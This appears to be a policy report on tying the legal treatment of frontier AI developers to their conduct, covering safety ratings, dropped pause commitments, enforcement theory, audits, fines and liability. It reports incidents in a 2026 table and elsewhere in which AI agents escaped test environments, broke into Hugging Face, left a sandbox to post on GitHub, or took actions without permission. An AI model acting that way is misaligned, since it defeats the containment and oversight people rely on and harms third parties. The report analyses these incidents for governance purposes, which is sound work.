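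The institute acknowledges that it relies mainly on what companies publish, can't verify their claims, and can't assess some important practices at all, such as how much companies invest in protecting model weights from theft. It keeps each expert's grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much they disagreed. The summer edition's evidence ends on 3 June 2026, before the break-in at Hugging Face.

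Mistral disputes its last-place ranking, saying that the framework doesn't suit its way of developing open-weight models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. This complaint is fair for some indicators, such as protection against users who retrain a model to remove its safeguards. But a company with open models can still publish a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai also release open models, and both scored more than twice as high as Mistral.

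### A rating of safety frameworks alone

A second rating avoids some of these problems by assessing only the text of companies' published safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies for SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management. They gave each company between 0 and 100 per cent on each of 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm promises scored higher than phrases like "we may consider".

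Anthropic came first with 34 per cent and OpenAI second with 33. Meta scored 21 per cent, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 16. The median was 18, and Cohere had the lowest score, 8. The scores are low partly because the criteria come from industries with decades of practice. But a company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 51 per cent, which means that much better frameworks were already possible.

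The five companies in both ratings rank in the same order, except that Meta is one point ahead of Google DeepMind here and well behind it in the index. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators for its section on safety frameworks and drew on SaferAI's evidence, although its panel did its own scoring. Stelling and colleagues cite another rating, AI Lab Watch, that gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta only 5. They attribute the divergence to their focus on explicit promises, whereas other raters also consider research and the reports that accompany each model.

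Stelling and colleagues disclose a possible conflict of interest. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an AI company that came third with 24 per cent.

Individual practices differ more than the totals, and an outsider could check many of them. Anthropic was the only company with a dedicated executive risk officer. OpenAI had a board committee that could reverse management's decisions on safety. On external audit and review, Anthropic scored 75 per cent, while Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI each scored 10 per cent. However, Anthropic's audits would check only whether it followed its procedures. None of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

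Stelling and colleagues stress that a good document doesn't prove good conduct. Their method may underrate a careful company that writes little and overrate a careless one that writes well. The index found a similar mismatch at Meta, whose whistleblowing policy looked reasonable while the company was enforcing an agreement that stopped someone from criticising it.

### Promises that developers dropped

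*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), makes the most sweeping charge about broken promises. It claims that over two years each of the three leading developers "walked back or worked around" its own safety commitments, and that no external standard stopped them. It doesn't specify which commitments, but the ratings include examples for all three developers.

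Anthropic's is the clearest example. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, described levels of capability and the precautions each level would require. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the precautions in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. The index describes its replacement as a "consideration" of a pause, dependent on what competitors do.

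The new version also gave outsiders more to examine. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has sections on regular risk reports and external review of them, as well as a roadmap for future safety work. Anthropic thus replaced a promise about what it would do in a crisis with promises about what it would disclose. Disclosure promises are easier to check, but they offer less protection if the reports are alarming.

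Anthropic (2026) says the governance of such risks should be "proportional, iterative, and exportable". A policy designed to be iterative will change as the company learns. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. The competitive pressure described in the previous section gives Anthropic a reasonable argument for not pausing alone. But frontier developers were already competing in 2023, and anyone who believed the original promise had good reason to think Anthropic had allowed for that.

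The other leading developers made similar changes that drew less attention. According to the index, OpenAI's updated framework lets it adjust its requirements if competitors behave differently, and its leadership can override its internal safety advisory group. Google DeepMind effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and Meta also weakened its own. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) takes these findings as a sign that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have replaced it with anything durable.

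The companies mostly answer that they would still pause if others did. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. Google DeepMind's chief executive has also said he would support a pause. But the Future of Life Institute points out that none of the three has offered to pause first or defined what would trigger or end a pause.

xAI's record includes a more straightforward breach. It released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document that normally reports a model's test results, although its framework committed it to sharing them. Stelling and colleagues add that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which the final version of August 2025 left out. Grok 4's results on cyber tests were above the thresholds in the draft.

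SB 53 allows fines for a breach like xAI's, but not for a published and justified change like Anthropic's, so ARI's complaint that developers can revise their commitments at will is still largely true in California. For a regulator who wants to predict behaviour, xAI's breach is stronger evidence of carelessness than Anthropic's revision, which mainly shows that a company can drop a promise it no longer wants to keep.

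### Promises that developers kept

Developers have kept many promises too. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, on subjects such as testing, security and public reporting. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence that each of 16 companies had kept them.

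OpenAI scored 83 per cent, the average was 53, and Apple came last with 13. Apple had signed a year after the first group, and some of the commitments were a poor fit for companies that don't mainly develop models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon had the six highest scores, all at least 60 per cent. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. A zero means only that Wang and colleagues found no adequate evidence in the company's own disclosures up to the end of 2024. Some companies may protect their weights well but not disclose it for security reasons.

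Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. This is better evidence of a commitment than any policy document, because Anthropic gave up a contract to keep it. But such a limit is hard to police. When journalists asked Dario Amodei about Anthropic's possible role in a military strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he conceded that he didn't know how the military had used the system, but maintained that the use didn't violate the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision.

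The newest such promise is to admit the embedded outside evaluators that Amodei has proposed. Anthropic has hired Accenture for this work, but the index found that developers' payments already limit the independence of outside testing at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. No company in SaferAI's study promised not to interfere with outside findings, so the best test of the new promise will be whether evaluators can publish conclusions the company dislikes.

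### The incidents of 2026

Incidents show a developer's conduct more directly than its policies do, because the developer has to decide whom to tell and what to stop. Kahn, Constantin and the Institute for Law & AI described several incidents at OpenAI, and Amodei acknowledged others at his own company.

| Developer | When | Incident | Disclosure or response |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May 2026 | An incident involving RubyGems, which hosts shared code | Not reported by OpenAI, according to the Institute for Law & AI |
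| OpenAI | June 2026 | Breach of an Australian government health portal | OpenAI had not disclosed whether it reported the breach |
| OpenAI | Summer 2026 | Agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face | Paused part of its training for two weeks; asked California for a stricter law |
| OpenAI | 2026 | An unreleased model got out of its sandbox to post on GitHub | Paused deployment and built new safeguards |
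| Anthropic | 2026 | Incidents similar to the Hugging Face attack but less severe | Amodei acknowledged them and called for outside evaluators at every frontier company |

OpenAI's record is mixed. It changed its practices after two of the incidents, somewhat to its own disadvantage, but was much less forthcoming about the other two. A regulator who looked only at the Hugging Face incident would conclude that OpenAI responds seriously to failures, but would get a worse impression from the RubyGems incident. It also matters whether the law required a report.

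The index raises a different kind of incident at Google DeepMind and Meta. Lawsuits allege that the chatbot service Character.ai contributed to deaths and self-harm, and the reviewers counted this against Google DeepMind. For Meta, they cited a $375 million jury finding over children's safety. The family of Adam Raine is also suing OpenAI, alleging that it removed safeguards over time. All of these cases concern harms well outside the catastrophic risks that frontier laws target, and all but the jury finding are allegations. A regulator could still learn something from them about how a company weighs safety against growth.

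How a developer responds to an incident can matter as much as the incident itself. Reviewers credited Alibaba Cloud with having "properly addressed" an incident in which AI agents acted without permission. xAI, by contrast, got an F for current harms, and reviewers criticised the mass generation of child sexual abuse images with its Grok model.

The time a developer takes to disclose an incident after discovering it is a better measure of candour than the time since the incident happened. Suppose developer A searches its old logs in July, finds that one of its agents broke into another company's system in April, and reports this within three days. The report comes about three months after the break-in, but A disclosed it promptly once it knew, and the search itself was good conduct. A regulator would also have to ask how hard the company had been looking, because this measure alone does not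 penalise a developer for failing to look.

### What government tests compare

The UK AI Security Institute can compare models without relying on what their developers choose to reveal. In one comparison covering 122 runs, it recorded Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 taking 17 actions without permission and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol taking 2.

The gap between 17 and 2 is large and unlikely to be chance. If both models had the same number of opportunities and their actions were independent, two models equally prone to overstepping would produce a split this uneven less than once in a thousand times. That calculation may overstate the evidence, because a model that oversteps once in a run may be more likely to do so again.

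However, this gap is between two models under test conditions, where the testers choose the task, the instructions and the tools. When a company deploys a model, the company decides who can use it, which tools it can reach and who monitors it, and can use stricter controls to compensate for a model's bad behaviour. A test of the model's behaviour wouldn't reflect a decision such as Anthropic's to keep the first Mythos model from general release.

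Anthropic also has the highest score in the AI Safety Index, although its model did worse in this test. These results are compatible because the index mostly covers company conduct, while the test measures model behaviour. Developers influence their models' behaviour through training, so repeated bad results across several generations would start to be evidence about the company. A single result becomes evidence of conduct when the developer learns of it and either fixes the problem or releases the model anyway.

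### Does openness make a developer look worse?

The number of incidents that the public knows about depends on three things:

known incidents = (incidents that happen) × (share the developer notices) × (share it discloses)

Suppose developer A has four incidents in a year, notices 90 per cent of them and discloses all those it notices. On average, the public will hear of 3.6. Developer B has ten incidents, notices 40 per cent and discloses half of those, so the public hears of two on average. Judged by disclosed incidents, B looks almost twice as safe as A, although it has two and a half times as many incidents.

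In the AI Safety Index, OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its external tests relate to its internal use of a model. It said the testing finished only after a period of broad internal use, and the institute then recommended that it evaluate these risks before such use. The advice is sensible, but the other eight companies avoided the same criticism by not disclosing this information, and some of them may do worse.

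Testing can also raise the count, because a developer that tests more will notice more and because tests of capable agents are themselves risky. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face from a test environment, so a company that ran no such tests could not have had that incident. The Future of Life Institute ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment because of its broad range of evaluations and work with outside testers. OpenAI clearly should have contained its tests better, but the Hugging Face attack is not a reason to think it should have tested less. The documented cases are too few to show how much of the difference in incident counts comes from testing. To find out, a regulator would need to know how many hours each company spends testing agents and compare incidents per hour.

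Ratings tend to have the opposite bias, because companies score worse when they disclose less. Wang and colleagues gave no credit without published evidence, and companies without a published framework did badly in the index. Even experts disagree about what to infer when there is no evidence either way. Nobody had reported whistleblowers or retaliation at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, and some of the index's reviewers found "not much to evaluate" there, while others noted the lack of reported incidents. A secretive company can therefore look bad in a rating and good in a list of incidents for the same conduct.

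Mandatory reporting would reduce the penalty on openness, since every company would have to disclose the same things. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for a federal law, adds that no developer should face a penalty for a truthful disclosure alone. These rules would do much more to get companies to disclose problems than to find them. B could still avoid bad news by not looking for it, unless inspectors also checked how well it searches for problems.

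### Differences between companies and changes within them

A company's past record is a poor basis for deciding how to regulate it if its conduct changes more over time than it differs from its rivals' conduct. In a rough comparison of the index's two editions, no score among the three leaders changed by more than 0.07 points, while the smallest gap between adjacent ranks in that group was 0.27 in the summer edition. The differences between the leaders are modest, but they lasted from one edition to the next.

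The reverse is true of the five companies behind them, whose scores changed by 0.33 points on average, more than the 0.19-point range that separated them in the winter. A regulator relying on the winter edition would have treated xAI as the best of the five, but by July it ranked fourth among them.

The top of the rankings may also be less stable than it looks. Between the two editions, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and one reviewer thought this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B-, apparently because the panel valued the detail and the outside reviews in the new policy. SaferAI ranked Anthropic first, but it rated the previous version of the policy, so its ranking doesn't settle whether the change was an improvement.

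Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened their pause commitments, and a ranking can't show a decline that its leading companies share. Officials who inspected only the lowest-ranked developer more closely would have had no reason to react to any of these four. The common floor has to address such shared declines. The strongest evidence for treating one developer more strictly than another is particular acts, such as releasing a model without the promised test results, and the weakest is the few tenths of a point that separate Anthropic from OpenAI. None of this evidence measures how likely either company is to cause a catastrophe.

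## How could legal treatment depend on a developer's conduct?

Legal scholars have mostly studied how officials can escalate from persuasion to punishment when a company breaks the rules. Economists have studied how officials can use a company's record to prevent more violations with fewer inspections. Both groups worked mainly on problems such as pollution, where a single violation rarely causes a disaster, which limits how far their ideas apply to frontier AI.

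### The enforcement pyramid

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite (1992) argued in *Responsive Regulation* that officials should start gently and get tougher only if a company doesn't cooperate. They drew the possible responses as a pyramid, with persuasion at the wide base because officials use it most. The next levels are warning letters, civil fines, criminal penalties and suspension of the company's licence, and the tip is permanent loss of the licence. A company that fixes the problem moves back down.

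Persuasion takes few resources, and it is often enough for a company that means well. Punishing such a company first can teach its managers to hide problems and call their lawyers. Persuasion also works on reluctant companies, but only because they know that punishment will follow if they don't comply.

Moderate sanctions matter because officials hesitate to use drastic ones. Few people would expect them to halt a $40 billion business over one late report, so threatening a halt does little to make developers report on time. American frontier AI law lacks sanctions between the states' small fines and the emergency order proposed in the FRONTIER Act.

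Ayres and Braithwaite also favoured "enforced self-regulation", in which a company writes its own rules, the regulator approves them, and the law punishes the company for breaking them. California's SB 53 does this for safety frameworks, except that no regulator approves them.

In *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008), Robert Baldwin and Julia Black pointed out that officials can't climb the pyramid step by step when the risk is catastrophic, and may have to start near the top. They also argued that a company's culture or its competitors may influence it more than the regulator does, and that harsh sanctions can make it hard to move back down because they damage the relationship that persuasion depends on. The points about catastrophe and competition are the most serious for frontier AI. A developer that expects to lose its customers to a faster rival won't slow down because of a warning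 letter.

Some evidence also weighs against relying on the soft steps of an enforcement pyramid. Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that one additional fine for water pollution cut statewide violations by about two-thirds in the following year, while non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect. Frontier developers may care more about their reputations than the polluters did, but a pyramid for AI should probably reach real penalties after one warning.

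### Harrington's model

The economist Winston Harrington (1988) wanted to explain why most American companies seemed to obey pollution rules even though inspections were rare and fines were small. In his model, officials divide companies into two groups, and they inspect one group more often and fine it more heavily. A company caught breaking the rules moves into the strict group and can return to the ordinary group after an inspection finds it compliant. Companies therefore have more to lose from a violation than the immediate fine.

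As a simplified example, suppose compliance costs a developer 10 in each period, the law caps the fine at 20, and an inspection always detects a violation. The developer discounts future costs by a factor of 0.9 per period, so a cost of 10 next period matters as much to it as a cost of 9 today.

Under one rule for everyone, the developer complies if the expected fine is at least as large as the saving from a violation:

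(chance of inspection) × 20 ≥ 10

Officials therefore have to inspect it 50 per cent of the time.

Now suppose that a developer caught violating pays the fine and enters a strict tier in the next period. In that tier, extra audits and slower releases cost it 30 per period on top of the usual 10 for compliance. Officials inspect it 40 per cent of the time and return it to the ordinary tier as soon as they find it compliant. The chance of inspection needed in the ordinary tier can be calculated in four steps.

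1. A stay in the strict tier costs 30 in the first period. There is a 60 per cent chance that no inspector comes, in which case the developer faces the same prospect again one period later. The cost of a stay is therefore 30 + 0.9 × 0.6 × (cost of a stay), which gives 30 ÷ 0.46, or 65.2.
2. A developer caught in the ordinary tier pays 20 now and starts its stay next period. At today's value, that costs it 20 + 0.9 × 65.2, or 78.7.
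3. The developer complies if (chance of inspection) × 78.7 is at least 10. A chance of 12.7 per cent, or about 13 per cent, is enough.
4. The developer also has to prefer compliance once it is in the strict tier. A violation there saves 10, but has a 40 per cent chance of costing it another 78.7 in fines and continued supervision. The expected cost is 31.5, so it complies.

With five developers, officials would make an average of 2.5 inspections per period under the uniform rule and about 0.6 with the strict tier. If every developer complies and inspectors make no mistakes, no developer enters the strict tier.

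The saving shrinks if the developer cares less about the future. With a discount factor of 0.5, which might describe a company racing for a short-term lead, a stay costs 30 ÷ 0.7, or 42.9. The total cost of getting caught falls to 20 + 0.5 × 42.9, or 41.4, and the required chance of inspection rises to about 24 per cent. Officials can't observe how much a developer cares about the future, so they should inspect often enough to deter an impatient one.

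The extra 30 is not part of Harrington's scheme, in which the strict group faces only more inspections and larger fines. These cost nothing to a company that always complies, so the scheme has no advantage if officials want full compliance, as Friesen (2001) shows in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*. It saves inspections only if officials accept partial compliance, because companies with moderate compliance costs violate while in good standing and comply while in the strict group.

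Friesen's own scheme needs even fewer inspections because it moves companies into the strict tier at random and never inspects the others. But the others always violate the rules, so it would be a bad way to supervise developers of dangerous models. Making the strict tier expensive even for compliant developers avoids this problem, but a developer moved there without justification also bears that expense.

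People respond to these incentives less reliably than the model assumes. In *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, Cason and Gangadharan (2006) tested Harrington's scheme on 114 students, who played for small sums. In one version, compliance cost 200, while the expected fine was 10 in the ordinary group and 150 in the strict group. A student in the strict group who was inspected and found compliant had a 90 per cent chance of leaving it. The model predicts that everyone in the strict group will comply and nobody in the ordinary group will. The actual compliance rates were 63 per cent in the strict group and 11 per cent in the ordinary group.

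The prospect of release made a difference, since most students in the strict group complied even though the expected fine was lower than the cost of complying. But more than a third broke the rule when obeying it would have paid better. Companies with lawyers and accountants may calculate more carefully than students. Even so, officials should set inspection rates well above the theoretical minimum of 13 or 24 per cent.

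### Why the logic fails for irreversible harm

A strict tier punishes violations after they happen, so it works only if society can tolerate the delay. If a developer in the example violates the rules anyway, officials who inspect 12.7 per cent of the time will take almost eight periods on average to catch it. If each violation has a 1 per cent chance of causing an irreversible disaster, the chance of a disaster before officials catch the developer is about 7 per cent, compared with 2 per cent if they inspect half the time. Less frequent inspections deter developers who respond to the threat just as well, but they give less protection against those who don't.

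The threat can also deter only so much. The patient developer loses 78.7 if it is caught, so if it could gain 100 by rushing, even certain inspection wouldn't stop it. A company that expects to be unassailable within a year has even less reason to fear next year's audits. And if a violation causes a catastrophe, it may destroy much else along with the company that officials would have punished.

Officials can use a developer's record to decide how closely to check its habits, such as how quickly it reports incidents and fixes known weaknesses. But they need to check for catastrophic capabilities before every release, even if the developer has a perfect record.

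### Audits and inspections by record

The simplest way to tie legal treatment to conduct is to vary the time between audits. A statute could require one audit a year for every developer and list the facts that shorten the interval, such as two seriously late reports within three years. If any of these applied to a developer, the regulator would notify it and schedule the next audit in three months instead of twelve. The auditors would also look more closely, for example by reading test logs and interviewing staff as well as checking documents. The interval would return to a year after enough clean audits.

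Basing legal treatment on a developer's conduct depends on a supply of trustworthy auditors. California's AB 1405, signed in September 2026, creates a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From then on, nobody may sell or conduct an AI audit covered by the law without registering. Auditors must avoid conflicts of interest and may not retaliate against whistleblowers on their staff. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the registry. California has therefore adopted a form of conduct-based treatment for auditors before doing so for developers.

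The rules on independence are weaker than in an earlier version of the bill, which would have barred auditors from taking a job with an audited company for 12 months after the audit. The official summary of the final law mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job during the audit, so an auditor who hopes to work for a developer later still has a reason to be lenient. AB 1405 also doesn't require any developer to have an audit. For now, demand for audits will have to come from Illinois, where annual audits begin a year before California's registry has to open, or from developers who volunteer.

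### Conditions on release after an incident

An incident can reveal a particular weakness, and officials can require the developer to fix it before moving on. If an agent escapes from a test environment, the process might go like this:

1. The developer reports the escape, and officials work out with an outside evaluator which safeguard failed.
2. Officials set a condition that addresses this failure. For example, a team of outside testers must spend two weeks trying to break out of the rebuilt environment without success.
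3. Until the developer meets the condition, it may not release its next model or give that model the same tools internally.
4. The evaluator confirms the result and the condition ends.

Step 3 has to cover internal use, because agents can do damage during tests and training, as they did at Hugging Face. A delay would also cost a developer far more than current fines. If a new model would bring in an extra $500 million a month (an invented figure), a two-month delay would cost the developer $1 billion, a thousand times California's maximum fine for a violation.

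Officials also need a way to enforce the condition. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) describes a national registry that could provide one. Developers would register their most advanced models and tell the government in confidence how they trained and tested them and what risks they know about. They wouldn't have to meet any safety standard to register. Commercial buyers would face penalties if they used a model without checking its registration, much as employers do if they don't check that a new employee may legally work in the country.

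The government could stop most commercial use of a model by suspending its registration, because buyers would have to keep checking the registry. Hadfield has in mind newly discovered dangers, such as a capability that one developer reports and others haven't yet tested for. Lawmakers could also use suspension when a developer ignores a condition after an incident. Suspension would work much less well for an open-weight model, since criminals and hobbyists with their own copies wouldn't check the registry.

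### Penalties that depend on history and candour

A fine can rise with the number of previous violations, as in New York and Illinois, and fall if the developer reports its own violation. These adjustments can conflict, because a developer may not report a violation if doing so would make its next fine larger.

Suppose the normal fine is F. A developer that reports its own violation gets a discount, while one that hides it pays a multiple of F if officials find out. Reporting is cheaper if:

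1 − discount < (chance of discovery) × (multiple for hiding it)

If officials discover 30 per cent of hidden violations and double the fine for them, a developer that hides a violation can expect to pay, on average, 60 per cent of the normal fine. The discount for confessing therefore has to be more than 40 per cent to make confessing cheaper. If officials discover only 10 per cent, the discount has to be more than 80 per cent. A regulator that rarely finds violations itself has to waive nearly all of the fine or make the penalty for hiding a violation much larger. The discount should apply only to fines, not to compensation, because victims have lost just as much whether or not the developer confessed.

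It is less obvious how steeply fines should rise with a company's history of violations. In a study of American water pollution, Shimshack and Ward (2018) found that an additional sanction deterred ten times as many violations when regulators directed it at companies that seldom violated. This was because regulators seldom had to carry out their threats against those companies, not because the companies were more sensitive to penalties on balance. The finding is a good argument against letting a developer with a clean record off its first fine. If officials want to reward such a developer, they would do better to cut routine inspections than to weaken the threat of a fine.

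### Safe harbours and presumptions of care

Liability can also depend on conduct. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes the certification scheme outlined in the first section, which would protect certified developers from most lawsuits over other people's misuse of their models. The government would license several private bodies to set the standards, and each developer could choose among them. The chosen body could withdraw the protection if the developer stopped complying, and the government could revoke the licence of a body that ignored violations. Developers would remain liable if their own model escaped during testing and harmed someone.

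Ball compares AI to electricity and the telephone. If a fraudster calls his victims, they can't sue the phone company. He also thinks courts are a poor place to set safety standards, because judges and juries without technical expertise would decide them through whichever cases arrived first. He notes that only about half of the money awarded in tort cases reaches the victims, and the rest goes to legal and administrative costs. The telephone comparison is weak for the most dangerous requests, though. Unlike a phone company, which doesn't help the caller plan the fraud, a frontier model might give expert help with a weapon, and its developer can train it to refuse.

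California considered a more generous version in SB 813. The bill's March 2025 text would have let a private body designated by the attorney general certify AI models. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), everyone involved with a certified model would have been protected from claims for injury or property damage, unless their misconduct was intentional. Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow, sponsored the bill and hoped to become a certifier.

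The committee gave the example of a company that puts a certified driving system into its cars despite noticing serious safety problems. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the victim's family couldn't sue either the company or the developer. The committee also warned that certifiers competing for customers might lower their standards, and that a certified developer would have little reason to do more than the certificate required.

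A simple calculation supports this last objection. Suppose developer A has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of contributing to 1,000 deaths through misuse of its model, as in the example from the first section, and courts award $10 million per death. Its expected damages are $10 million a year. If a new safeguard costs $3 million a year and halves the risk, it saves A $5 million a year in expected damages, so A would buy it. With full immunity, the safeguard would save A nothing, so A would buy it only if the certifier required it or A had other reasons to.

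A rebuttable presumption of due care keeps more of the incentive to be careful than immunity does. The Senate committee's amendments replaced the immunity with such a presumption, so a court would assume that the developer of a certified model had been careful until the victims produced evidence to the contrary. This would still have favoured developer A over developer B, because evidence of B's carelessness would be easier to find.

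Lawmakers dropped the presumption too. By June 2026, SB 813 would instead have had a state commission write two standards, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). A minimum standard would have covered compliance with state law, and an advanced one would have identified systems that went substantially beyond it. Lawmakers could have attached rewards to the advanced standard later. But amendments on 24 August removed the commission and the standards. BSA, a trade association for software companies, welcomed the change.

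The governor signed the reduced bill on 9 September. The office of its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, describes it as a voluntary framework. The state has until January 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify as "independent verification organizations", a status for those with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) contains no safe harbour or presumption. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

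That clause refers only to whether an audit took place, not to whether the developer passed it. It also adds little to existing law. The Consumer Attorneys of California, a lawyers' group that opposed the original immunity, had pointed out that courts could already consider whether a defendant followed meaningful safety standards. A's good audits might therefore help it in court and B's bad ones might hurt it, but a judge or jury would decide how much weight to give them.

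Another weakness of voluntary schemes is that B can decline to join and face the same liability as before. A safe harbour can reward A for being careful, but on its own it doesn't require B to do anything.

### Insurance and government purchasing

If the law required every frontier developer to carry liability insurance, insurers would have a reason to study each developer's conduct. An insurer would base the premium on the developer's expected claims plus its own costs and profit, so it would charge more if it found poor safeguards. If damages are $10 million per death, A's expected claims are $10 million a year and B's are $50 million, because B's risk of the same incident is five times as high. If the insurer adds 30 per cent for costs and profit, A pays $13 million a year and B pays $65 million.

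In practice, the difference in premiums would probably be much smaller. The incident in this example would cost $10 billion, and an insurer would likely limit how much of that it covered. If the policy covers only the first $1 billion, the premiums fall to $1.3 million for A and $6.5 million for B. The $5.2 million difference is about 0.01 per cent of B's revenue. The insurer would also have to guess at the risks, since it has no claims from past AI catastrophes to learn from.

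If liability is very uncertain, companies may be unable to get insurance. Ball describes how American makers of vaccines, aircraft and sports equipment struggled to find or afford cover in the 1980s. Mandatory insurance could then unintentionally force developers out of the market, starting with small ones. It seems more useful for frequent, moderate harms such as fraud and data breaches, where insurers would soon have enough claims to tell careful developers from careless ones. Broad legal immunity would undermine the requirement, because developers that can't be held liable don't need cover.

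Governments can also make their purchases depend on a developer's conduct. An agency could ask bidders for their latest audit and refuse to buy from a developer with unresolved serious findings until an auditor confirmed the repairs. The Senate committee suggested that trust from customers and government procurement officers might be enough reward for certification, without immunity. California's legislature passed purchasing standards for automated decision systems in 2024, but the governor vetoed them because he expected delays and higher costs.

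Government purchasing affects only developers that want contracts, and the buyer's interests may conflict with safety. Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract over such a conflict. Because an agency could use contracts to punish caution as well as reward it, any purchasing rule should rely on an outside auditor's findings rather than the agency's own opinion of the company.

### Designing a conduct-based scheme

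Lawmakers would first have to decide which conduct counts. The best candidates are avoidable acts that officials can prove with documents, such as reporting an incident long after discovering it, using a model internally before finishing the required tests, misleading an auditor, or missing a deadline to fix a known weakness. Ratings by outside groups shouldn't count, because small changes in method can alter them. A company's opinions on AI policy shouldn't count either. The law should also judge conduct against the same requirements for every developer, not against each developer's own framework, so that no developer gains by promising less.

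Someone also has to establish these facts. SB 813 lets a verification organisation accept payment from the developer it assesses, provided the payment doesn't depend on the result. This rules out paying directly for a favourable result, but a developer that dislikes the result can still hire a different organisation next year. The regulator could prevent this by choosing the organisation from the registry and billing the developer.

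Anthropic's framework of June 2026, which the Assembly committee quotes, would also have outside evaluators publish a review of each developer's risk report and say whether they disagreed with its main claims. The evaluators would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise criticise how the developer behaved during the review, so an attempt to obstruct them would become public. After hearing the developer's side, officials would decide whether the findings justified stricter treatment.

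Regulators shouldn't count an incident against a developer merely because it happened, since that would punish disclosure. They should count a failure to fix the cause or a late report, with the delay measured from the day the developer discovered the incident. A developer could exploit this rule by not looking for incidents. Auditors can make that harder by reading the full logs of a random sample of test runs. If they find a serious incident that any reasonable search would have caught, regulators should count the missed incident against the developer.

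Developers in the strict tier need a way to leave it, partly because inspectors make mistakes. Cason and Gangadharan note that if companies can never leave one tier and inspectors sometimes wrongly find compliant companies in violation, every company eventually ends up in that tier. If each inspection had a 5 per cent chance of error, 64 per cent of fully compliant developers would be wrongly found in violation at least once in 20 inspections.

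The prospect of leaving the strict tier also gives developers a reason to comply while they are in it. In the worked example, the expected fine in that tier is 40 per cent of 20, or 8, less than the 10 that compliance costs, so a developer with no hope of release would violate. Officials could require two clean inspections before release instead of one. This would make a stay in the strict tier more costly and reduce the required chance of inspection in the ordinary tier from 13 to 8 per cent, but it would also increase the harm to a developer from a false finding. Requiring two clean inspections seems reasonable if developers can appeal quickly against mistaken findings.

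Good standing should expire when a developer trains a much more capable model. Auditors should then examine the new model before the developer benefits from its record again.

Finally, the law has to set minimum duties and checks for every developer, however good its record. These should include at least outside confirmation, before each release, that the tests for catastrophic capabilities are complete and that the safeguards are adequate given the results. They should also include basic security for model weights, prompt incident reports, whistleblower protection and a yearly audit. A developer's record would then affect only what officials require beyond the minimum, plus some advantages in court and in purchasing that don't weaken any safety duty.

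### A, B and C under one scheme

Suppose Congress enacts such a scheme. The minimum requirements apply to every developer with a sufficiently capable model, except for the yearly company audit, which applies only to developers spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Incident reports are due within 72 hours of discovery. Each day of delay costs 0.0025 per cent of annual revenue, which is $1 million each for developers A and B and $1,500 for developer C. A developer that commits two serious violations within three years enters the strict tier and leaves it after two clean audits in a row.

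| | A | B, after two violations | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for catastrophic capabilities | Outside confirmation before release | The same | The same, at the government's expense |
| Company audits | Every year | Every three months | None |
| Daily fine for a late report | $1 million | $2 million | $1,500 |
| Lawsuits over misuse | Presumption of due care | No presumption | Presumption of due care for a model that passed |
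| Government contracts | Open | Closed until auditors confirm repairs | Open |

A again finds an old break-in in its logs and reports it within three days. It fixes the weakness, so its standing doesn't change. It also finishes a test three days later than its own framework promised, but this doesn't change its standing either, because the test was finished before release and confirmed by outsiders. In the autumn A trains a much more capable model, and auditors inspect its safeguards before A can use the model widely inside the company. A's good record doesn't let it skip this inspection.

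B tries to release a model before finishing its tests, and the outside evaluator refuses to confirm them, so B has to wait like any other developer. In March an audit finds that B gave its staff full access to another new model before completing the tests required for internal use. This is B's first serious violation. In May B discovers a break-in by one of its agents and takes sixty days to report it.

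The report is 57 days late, so the basic fine is $57 million. Because this is B's second serious violation, the fine doubles to $114 million, which is less than 0.3 per cent of B's annual revenue. B also enters the strict tier in July. It can't release its next model until outside testers have tried and failed to break out of its rebuilt test environment. If this takes two months and B loses $500 million in sales each month, the delay costs it about nine times as much as the fine. B can return to the ordinary tier after clean audits in October and January.

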